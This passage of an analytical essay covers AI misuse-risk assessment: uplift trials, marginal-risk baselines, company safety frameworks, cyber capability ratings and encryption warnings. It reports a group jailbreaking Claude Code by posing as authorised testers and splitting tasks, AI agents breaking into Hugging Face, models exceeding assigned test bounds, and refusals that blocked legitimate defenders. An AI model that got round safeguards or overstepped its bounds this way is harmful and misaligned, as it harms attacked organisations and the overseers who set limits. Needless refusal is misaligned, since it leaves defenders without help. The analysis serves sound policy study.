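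Very low success rates cause a similar problem. If a model raised the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, a trial would need nearly 5,000 people in each group to detect the change with the reliability that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. No laboratory could run a trial that large. Yet a fivefold increase could matter a lot if many people tried. For example, if 20 independent groups each had a 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded.

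The number of attempts, another factor in the expected-harm formula, may depend on the model. But researchers recruit and pay their participants, so a trial can't measure how many people would have started on their own. Hong and colleagues found that people with models began more of the tasks, which is weak evidence that models make difficult work look more approachable, though these participants were in the laboratory anyway.

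The trial may also underestimate what a skilled user could get from a model. Images can help a model diagnose laboratory problems, but 40% of the participants with models never uploaded one. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, however, so more use alone might not have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because people are getting better at using models and developers are building tools specifically for biology.

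Written tests become outdated even faster than trials. Mythos 5 scores more than twice as high as the experts on the virology exam, so the expert baseline no longer helps anyone judge whether the next model is more dangerous. Small changes in scores can also be misleading. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below its predecessor's 0.81 and the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that left out details listed in the marking scheme, and does not believe the model is less capable.

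Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a model's exam scores and running trials with people as occasional checks. That would be quick enough to keep up with new releases, but it depends on exam scores reliably predicting uplift. Their review contains only nine uplift ratios, from five evaluations with different tasks and scoring methods, which is far too little data to show that scores do this. The laboratory trial is another reason for caution, because its models had done very well in exams but the people using them mostly failed. Repeating the same laboratory tasks with newer models, and adding a group of experienced biologists, would provide better data.

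## Comparing a release with what already exists

The laboratory trial compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. A company deciding whether to release a new model may prefer to compare it with existing models, because the people the company worries about can already use those. If existing models give the same help, the new one may change very little. The marginal-risk argument is that we should judge a release by the risk it adds, not by all the harm its users could do.

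Suppose 10,000 people use a new chatbot to write fraudulent emails, and 9,900 of them would have sent equally convincing emails without it. The chatbot has then added 100 fraudsters. If the company refused all 10,000 requests, it would stop only those 100 from committing fraud.

"Marginal" means additional, not small. The first model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen would have an enormous marginal risk. An equally capable model released a month later might have almost none, although the public would still be in just as much danger. A small percentage increase can also do a lot of harm. If fraud costs victims $100 billion a year, a release that raises those losses by 1% costs them another $1 billion a year. Marginal risk can be negative if a model helps defenders more than attackers.

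### Six steps for finding the marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) adapts a method from computer security to estimate the marginal risk of models with open weights. Its 25 authors include staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open models. One of the paper's examples is digitally altered sexual images. These are harmful in themselves, so the marginal risk depends mostly on how many more people become victims.

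The first step is to identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources. The people who make these images usually act alone or in online groups, and they target both acquaintances and public figures.

The second step is to establish how much risk exists without open models. People were altering images with Photoshop long before generative AI, and a Telegram bot that used older techniques produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.

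The third step is to examine existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates removal across platforms. But the software runs on ordinary devices and has spread widely, so Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open-source communities' efforts to discourage misuse will be enough.

The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences. Users can train an open model further until it produces sexual images of a particular person. Once someone shares that version, other people can make such images with far less skill than they would need with Photoshop. Users can also easily get round restrictions on an open model that the provider of a closed model could enforce. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents.

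The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Many image models run on a laptop or a phone, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. But authorities can act against versions made specifically for sexual images, as Britain has since done.

The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have excellent safeguards, people will keep misusing the models they already have and can share the results on encrypted or anonymous platforms. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose a considerable marginal risk in this case.

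Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about using open models to find software vulnerabilities. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, attackers already had automated tools for finding vulnerabilities, and defenders could use the new models too. But they also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The second assumption looks much less safe now that models can both find and exploit unknown flaws. The conclusion may have been right in 2024, but an estimate of marginal risk needs repeating as models improve.

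Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, each about a different threat, and found that only one fully covered the six steps. They concluded that research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for several threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They didn't claim that the studies were wrong or that the risk was low. Supporters of a release can say that nobody has demonstrated an increase in risk, and opponents can say that nobody has ruled one out. The six steps don't settle which side has the burden of proof.

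These comparisons also aren't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### Why the baseline decides the answer

The added risk depends on what we compare the release with. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company plans to publish a model's weights, and that attacks would then kill an expected 200 people a year. The table gives three possible baselines.

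| World without the new model | Expected deaths a year | Increase from the release |
|---|---|---|
| The internet but no AI | 100 | 100% |
| The internet and today's closed models | 120 | 67% |
| The internet, today's closed models and today's open models | 180 | 11% |

All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how much AI has changed the danger in total, which matters to a government deciding how much to spend on defences. The second measures what open models add when closed ones already exist. The third measures what this release would change now, since nobody can recall the open models people have already downloaded. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to quote the third.

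The second baseline also depends on how well closed models resist misuse. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because users can get around their safeguards too. If those safeguards were worse and the second figure were 170 instead of 120, nobody would be safer, but the increase from the release would fall from 67% to 18%.

A fixed baseline avoids this effect. OpenAI's lower threshold for biology uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, which is also the example in the company's "net new" criterion. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI compares its researchers' output with their 2024 baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, suggests a 2023 baseline for its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons.

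A model's assessed risk doesn't fall when a rival releases a similar model, as long as the baseline is fixed. If the baseline is updated with each release, a model that only matches last month's best is counted as adding no risk.

Fixed baselines become harder to use over time. A researcher in 2026 can't give a control group the internet of 2021, because search engines now show AI-written answers and the participants may have spent years learning from chatbots. A fixed baseline can also require expensive safeguards on a model weaker than others anyone can download, even though those safeguards would stop hardly anyone from getting the same help.

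### How small increases accumulate

Suppose a regulator permits any release that causes "no material increase" in risk, and treats a 10% increase as immaterial. Ten releases follow, each adding 10% to the level left by the one before. Every release passes the test, but together they raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1 to the tenth power), so 100 expected deaths a year would become about 259. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also warns that small increases in risk can add up.

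The test also gives companies a reason to split a release into parts. A company could not release a model that multiplies the risk by 2.6 all at once, but it could cause the same increase through ten small upgrades. Ten companies could also cause that increase with one small release each, without any of them planning it.

The example assumes that each release gives attackers something new. Ten equally capable models would not compound the risk in this way, because someone who already has one gains little from the other nine. The example also assumes that defences stay the same. If defenders cut the risk by 9% after each release, it would hardly change, since 1.1 × 0.91 is about 1. Small increases therefore accumulate when models keep becoming more capable, cheaper or easier to misuse and defenders can't keep up.

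### What companies permit themselves when rivals are careless

OpenAI and Anthropic both recognize that a rival's model could make their own precautions less useful. Under Section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, sharing information to support that claim.

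The first condition is a marginal-risk test with a moving baseline, because the overall risk already includes the rival's release. OpenAI could therefore meet it several times in a row while the total risk grew. The third condition lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards as long as they remain stronger than those of the least careful company. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 50%. OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective, although it would let through 49 times as many dangerous requests. Whether it met the first condition would depend on how many of the people it used to refuse were already getting the same help from the rival.

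Outside section 4.3, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the baseline risk from other developers' models, among other factors, when it judges whether a model has sufficient safeguards. The framework doesn't attach the three conditions to this judgement. Both provisions may change, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI's chief scientist said there was a strong sense of urgency to prepare for similar developments outside the company.

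Anthropic made a larger change in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The current version, 3.4, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes an initially "rather negative" reaction to the update. It also notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing protections.

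Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can also make that argument. Anthropic must then at least match their precautions before going ahead.

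These promises don't cover the case where a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the promises don't cover, but doesn't commit to one. Companies keep much of their research secret, so Anthropic may often be unsure which situation it is in. The promises don't require it to delay when it is unsure.

The policy does make the marginal-risk argument harder to use without explanation. If Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on this argument to proceed, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also discuss the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must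 both approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. This promise is valuable because it keeps the company from using a small marginal risk to suggest that the absolute risk is small.

### When one company's restraint achieves little

Suppose two companies have equally capable models. These figures are invented:

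| Safeguards | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Both companies are strict | 100 |
| One is strict and the other is lax | 190 |
| Both are lax | 200 |

Once one company is lax, most attackers use its model, so the other company's strictness prevents only 10 deaths a year. The strict company may also lose customers, which would leave it with less money for safety research and less influence over the industry. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A company in this position could reasonably conclude that it would save more lives by staying competitive, although the 10 deaths still count against that choice.

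The same figures also support the case against these clauses. When both companies are lax, each can truthfully say that its own laxity adds only 10 deaths. Those claims account for 20 deaths, but their combined laxity has caused 100. Under the marginal-risk argument, neither company is responsible for the other 80. Neither can do much alone, since returning to strict safeguards would only reduce deaths from 200 to 190.

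Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to prevent the risks a rival's systems pose, but the rival could avoid them. The rival could also treat the risks from Anthropic's systems as unavoidable.

The argument is weaker still if companies influence each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic, which he runs, tries to start a "Race to the Top". When a new recruit has chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits do this. If that is true, one company's restraint also reduces the risk from its rivals' models, and a marginal-risk analysis that treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed would leave out this benefit.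 Lowering standards might also encourage others to lower theirs, so a company that believes in its own influence should be especially reluctant to justify a release by citing its rivals' carelessness.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company didn't exist. This is a claim about marginal risk, but nobody can observe the baseline. Without Anthropic, its researchers might have made other companies safer, or competition might have been less intense.

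Recent events are some evidence that a company may hold back even when its rivals don't have to. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve future ones. Amodei said no safety incident led to the training delay.

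But he had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is at most a quarter as long as he thought desirable. Anthropic may have feared falling behind, which would support the argument that competition limits what one company will do alone. It may also have wanted to start with a short wait, since Amodei said the company might extend it. These measures are voluntary, so Anthropic can end them when it chooses.

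### Fixed baselines, risk budgets and joint assessment

One solution is to compare every release with the tools available in a fixed year, such as 2021. In the example of ten releases, a regulator would then measure the risk as 61% above its original level after the fifth release and 159% above it after the tenth. But the regulator could not blame the tenth company for the whole increase, because the nine earlier releases contributed to it. A fixed baseline is therefore better for deciding when safeguards become mandatory than for deciding who caused the danger. It would also help in the example of the two companies, because both would have to keep strict safeguards if their models were dangerous compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI already uses such a baseline for biology, but section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework allows exceptions to the resulting safeguards.

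A cumulative risk budget would limit the total increase from all releases. If the limit were 50 extra expected deaths a year, the first four releases in the example would bring the total from 100 to 146, and the regulator would refuse the fifth, which would bring it to 161. If the regulator allocated the budget first come, first served, companies would have a reason to rush their releases. It could instead divide the budget among them or auction shares, as some governments do with permits for carbon emissions. A company could return its share by withdrawing its model, unless it had released the weights openly, which would use up the share permanently. Better defences would make room for further releases.

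The main difficulty is measuring risk, since experts disagree widely about inputs such as the number of attackers. A regulator that can't tell whether the current risk is 100 deaths or 200 can't enforce a 10% limit on increases. It could more easily limit something it can count, such as the number of models above a capability threshold that are available without safeguards, though that would be a crude substitute for risk.

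The third repair is to have one assessor examine all the leading developers together. In the two-company example, the assessor would count all 100 additional deaths, while separate assessments would count only 20. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards. As a step in this direction, Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices, The Straits Times reports. Amodei wants legislation to include "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

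An evaluator at one company still can't work out the combined risk without information from the others, and competitors have good reasons not to share it. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits will have "teeth". Weak enforcement is the more serious problem, because an assessor who can only publish an opinion can't make two companies restore their safeguards at the same time. A regulator with authority over both could, but it couldn't recall weights people had already downloaded or control developers in countries that refused to take part.

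Regulators could also limit the pace of development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap suggested supplementing policies against dangerous releases with rules on the speed of AI development. In the example of ten releases, the risk would stay roughly level if defenders had time to reduce it by 9% before each new release. The regulator would then have to judge how quickly defences were improving, but would not need a precise estimate of the risk each model adds.

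## Code assistance: one skill for building, defending and attacking

Attackers use the same skill as the people who defend software, so time matters especially to the defenders. Suppose an online shop's program has a function that looks up a customer's order. To complete the function, a model has to work out what the rest of the program requires. To find a bug, it has to notice where the code does something its author didn't intend. A vulnerability is a bug that lets an outsider do something the owner doesn't allow, such as reading other customers' addresses, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Completing code, finding bugs, identifying vulnerabilities and writing exploits all depend on predicting what code will do, including in situations its author never considered.

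A developer therefore can't teach a model to program well without also teaching it much of what an attacker needs.

### Where the class changes

The table places each step in one of the three classes, judging it by how much an attacker would still have to do.

| What the model can do | What an attacker still needs | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a function | Nearly everything | Risk-increasing, but only slightly |
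| Find a bug | To know whether the bug affects security | Risk-increasing, but only slightly |
| Find a vulnerability | An exploit, a target with the flaw, and a way to avoid detection | Risk-increasing |
| Write a working exploit | A target that hasn't fixed the flaw, and the skill to do damage once inside | Usually risk-increasing |
| Carry out a whole attack when given a goal | Little more than the decision | Dangerous in itself, if the targets are important enough |

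The class usually changes between the last two rows, but it can change earlier. If thousands of hospitals run the same program, no fix exists, and the exploit alone can shut the program down, the ability to write that exploit is already dangerous in itself. Once the hospitals install a fix, the exploit is nearly useless.

None of these abilities is harmful in itself. Companies pay security testers to attack their networks, so even a complete attack can help its target. Permission plays the same role here as consent does for intimate images. However, a model usually can't determine whether a user has permission, because a tester and a criminal can send it identical requests about the same server.

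### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities as High or Critical once they pass certain thresholds. A model's abilities are High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or both the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

A model reaches Critical if it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" against well-protected targets, given "only a high level desired goal".

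The harms OpenAI associates with the two levels roughly match two of the classes. At High, it worries that automation will increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attack and defence. This is a risk-increasing effect because the attackers already exist. At Critical, it worries about catastrophe "from unilateral actors", meaning one person or group could cause it alone, so the capability is dangerous in itself.

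The match isn't exact. A model that can run a whole operation against a reasonably protected company could presumably do the same to a small clinic with no security staff. A High model leaves an attacker with little to do against the clinic. If thousands of such clinics were vulnerable at once, the total harm might be severe even though the model could not break into a bank.

### From GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra

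In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had done so for any model. The model belonged to OpenAI's line of programming assistants, which fits the view that hacking ability comes with coding ability.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in the institute's April results and in 6 of 10 in its May results. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol later succeeded in 7 of 10.

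The results establish that several models can sometimes finish the whole sequence, but ten attempts are very few. If the chance of success had been the same in April and May, luck alone would have produced a gap at least this large in May's favour nearly one time in five. OpenAI reports two successes in ten for its older model, GPT-5.5, while the institute had counted three.

In a long attack, small gains in reliability at each step also produce large gains in overall success. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of its attempts, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60%. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that gets through 16 steps has done much less than half the work. A simulation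 also can't fully represent a company whose staff notice an intruder and respond.

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it decided that Astra had. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of developing exploits from known security flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, the company built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

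This is strong evidence of skill, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI may have had other results that it did not publish. It was sensible not to wait for more evidence, because missing a warranted Critical rating could do far more harm than the delay caused by an unnecessary one.

The ratings measure a model's ability, not its willingness to help. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version of GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 95% of advanced cyber requests in OpenAI's tests, far more than the standard version, yet OpenAI still rated it High. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, received a Critical rating in November.

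### Misuse since 2025

The best-known case of criminals or spies using a coding assistant is the campaign of GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that the group had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each operation, but Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

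The group told Claude that the work was authorised security testing and gave it to Claude in small pieces. Most would have been ordinary in a real test, so judging them one at a time gave little warning. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work, and people had to check its claims.

Nobody knows what the group would have achieved without Claude, so Anthropic's percentage does not measure uplift. But it does suggest how the risk grows. If staff time limits the number of operations and a model does 80 to 90% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many. This is what OpenAI means by removing a bottleneck in its definition of the High level. Claude was risk-increasing for a state-sponsored group with money and trained people.

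Later cases have involved other models. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Gongora's *Digital security* mentions an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that the prime minister said AI had enabled. Neither account gives enough detail to judge how much the models contributed. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved no human attacker.

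### Drawing a line inside the skill

Developers can't withdraw coding help, so they try to restrict part of it. The most common method is refusal. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful cyber requests, runs separate classifiers to catch what the training misses, and investigates suspicious accounts afterwards. In its tests with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

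But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. A provider can reduce that chance by looking at an account's whole history. OpenAI says it now monitors high-risk users more broadly and refuses them a wider range of requests.

Anthropic has drawn a different kind of line in Claude Opus 5, between source code, the text that programmers write, and compiled software, the machine-readable version that customers normally receive. The distinction can serve as a very rough test of ownership, since a company usually has the source code of its own products, while an outsider often has only the compiled version. But anyone can read the source code of Linux or Firefox, and a defender who finds a virus on a server almost never has its source code.

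Capable models are also getting better at finding vulnerabilities without source code. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the vulnerabilities in a test where it had no access to the code.

Verified access depends on who the user is. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue covers finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks and checking that fixes work. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for vulnerability research, exploit testing and authorised attacks on systems. The boundary between the tiers is close to the step from finding a flaw to exploiting it, where the table's remaining obstacles also begin to disappear.

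Checking a user's identity is an imperfect substitute for checking that the user has permission to test a system. An approved tester could attack a company that never hired him, or a criminal could steal the tester's account. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also restricts high-risk tools to approved internet addresses and adds oversight for work on critical infrastructure.

The model must also stay within the limits of an authorised test. In an OpenAI test that tempted models to go beyond their assigned task, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for the previous version. At those rates, the new model would break the rules about 7 times in 10,000 such tests and the old one about 551 times. Even the lower rate may be too high for a model that can break into well-protected systems.

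### Removing the offensive part

Some Chinese companies have tried to leave the dangerous part of the skill out of the model, an approach known in product safety as safe design. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot AI removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding. The model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%.

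The filtering raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still succeeded at four fifths of the test and did better than its predecessor. Nobody has independently checked Moonshot's figures. If they are right, removing the offensive material left most of the offensive ability intact, presumably because general coding supplied it.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a marginal-risk standard with a moving baseline, so it would permit a more dangerous model once someone else had released one.

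Tencent took a similar approach with its model Hy4. The company said it had limited cybersecurity training data to defensive content, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. It filtered out material on exploit development, penetration testing and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). This also hinders defenders, because people who analyse malicious software depend on reverse engineering.

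Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba's latest Qwen model also has reduced offensive abilities, and that the company did not publish the full model's weights. These changes followed a Chinese government proposal in October to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The companies may have acted out of concern for safety, to prepare for the ban, or both.

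Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) quotes Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI security company Fangcun AI, who considers removing offensive material a good balance between cost and effectiveness. That seems reasonable as one measure among several. Moonshot's results suggest that removing this material makes a model somewhat worse at attacking but leaves it in the same class.

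### When safeguards stop the defenders

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its investigators turned to a leading commercial model for help, but the model's safeguards blocked them. The Indian Express reports that they then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights. Hugging Face did not name the commercial model, but according to the newspaper it was probably Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

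The refusal is easy to understand, because investigators have to examine the attacker's code and commands, so their requests contain what a filter looks for. But the result was perverse, since the agents had attacked with reduced safeguards while their victim faced full ones. GLM-5.2 was a much weaker attacker than the best American models, reaching step 11 of the British range on average, compared with 28.5 for them. It may still have been good enough to investigate the break-in, which is a different task.

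Like Hugging Face, many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards would at first create "more friction than we ultimately intend" and might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and some that do not appear directly related to security.

If attackers are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly block innocent people. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million security requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones. It would block 950 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

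The filter may still be justified, because one successful attack may do more harm than thousands of refusals. But developers should take into account the harm that refusals cause. Verified access can reduce that harm, but only for people who already have it. A small company that discovers an intruder at midnight can't wait several days for approval. Developers could help by approving emergency response teams in advance, including some that serve small companies.

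### Does the skill favour attackers or defenders?

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders are in a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives them a "potentially temporary" lead over attackers. Defenders can use the best models before attackers get equivalent ones. They also have the source code of their own systems and can search it before release, and one fix can protect every customer. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells models to defenders, but the argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives.

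The opposing argument starts with the point that an attacker may need only one serious flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until someone writes a fix, called a patch, and the owners of affected machines install it. Some hospital equipment and factory controllers run software whose maker no longer exists, so there may be nobody to write a patch.

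Anthropic's Amodei also doubts that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The Indian Express reports that he gave an example from biology, where a new virus might spread long before anyone could produce and distribute a vaccine. The example doesn't transfer well to software, because a company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day. A better reason for pessimism is that some computers never get updated.

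The speed of patching is therefore an important part of the dispute. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that, once patches were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. Mass exploitation of flaws on the list typically became visible within five days. These figures show that attackers were already much faster than many defenders before models could develop exploits by themselves.

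The share of machines still exposed when an exploit is ready depends on both speeds. Suppose that attackers start work when a patch comes out, since the patch may reveal where the flaw was, and that defenders fix half of the remaining machines every 55 days, or every 5 days if they work much faster. The table gives the share still exposed under these assumptions.

| Time in which defenders fix half the machines | Exploit ready after 30 days | Exploit ready after 1 day |
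|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 69% | 99% |
| 5 days | 2% | 87% |

Faster patching almost eliminates the danger from slow attackers, but it does little against those who have an exploit on the first day. If models shorten the time it takes to write exploits, defenders can't keep up just by installing patches faster. They also need to find flaws before anyone else does, install the most urgent updates automatically, and limit what an intruder can reach.

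AI has most visibly improved the search for flaws. SQ Magazine reports that OpenAI's Codex Security tool has scanned more than 30 million code changes in over 30,000 collections of code. OpenAI now thinks the main difficulty is fixing flaws in time. Its work on Linux illustrates the problem. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, while GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities. The two figures count different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the number of unfixed flaws. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, still have to check each proposed patch and make sure it doesn't break something else.

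Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on the target. A browser maker with a large security team and automatic updates can search its own code with the best models and send fixes within days, so AI may well make its product safer. A town council with ten-year-old software gains little from the same models, while the people attacking it gain a lot. Both sides of the argument could therefore be right about different targets, and a single figure for the balance between attack and defence would hide this.

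### The encryption warnings of December 2026

AI can also find weaknesses in the mathematics that software depends on. Encryption relies on problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, which protects much of the internet, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. A powerful enough quantum computer could recover them, so governments have adopted "post-quantum" methods designed to withstand one. Several of these methods use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

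On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an entirely impractical attack on a form of lattice-based encryption. Researchers who had reviewed it told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that it would need a quantum computer with at least 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum bits, which would require more atoms than the observable universe contains. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) reports that a review group of outside cryptographers found no practical break of any standard in use. Using the attack against the current post-quantum standards would take more computation than using attacks already known.

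Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a more alarming warning. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", which it described as a significant threat. A US official said the warning was about a discovery other than Anthropic's, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official would not say which companies had reported it.

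On the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged organisations to move to post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and called it "a big deal". The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’: Tech giants urge encryption overhaul after AI warning* reports that he told one person to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used cryptographic methods, was vulnerable. Nobody has confirmed this publicly.

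The NSA's technical guidance is more restrained. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that it doesn't say anyone has broken the methods the agency wants organisations to replace. The agency even suggests a larger version of RSA as a temporary measure for systems that can't yet change. That would be odd advice if it knew of a practical attack on RSA at every size, though the advice would be consistent with a weakness in the smaller versions.

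The two official statements can both be true, because an attack that doesn't exist yet can be a good reason to act now. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Suppose a spy copies a medical file in 2026 that should stay private until 2046. If someone breaks the encryption in 2036, the patient loses ten years of privacy, even if the original file was re-encrypted in 2035.

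### Can a finding be dangerous in itself?

The classification has so far applied only to capabilities. A finding is something that a model or its user has already discovered. The difference matters because someone who has the finding no longer needs the model. Refusals, account monitoring and verified access can stop a person from using Astra to look for a flaw, but not from using one they read about.

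The working definition of "dangerous in itself" extends fairly easily to findings. A short, practical method for breaking RSA on an ordinary computer would clearly qualify, because it could expose bank transactions, medical records and state secrets, and let criminals impersonate trusted websites or forge software updates.

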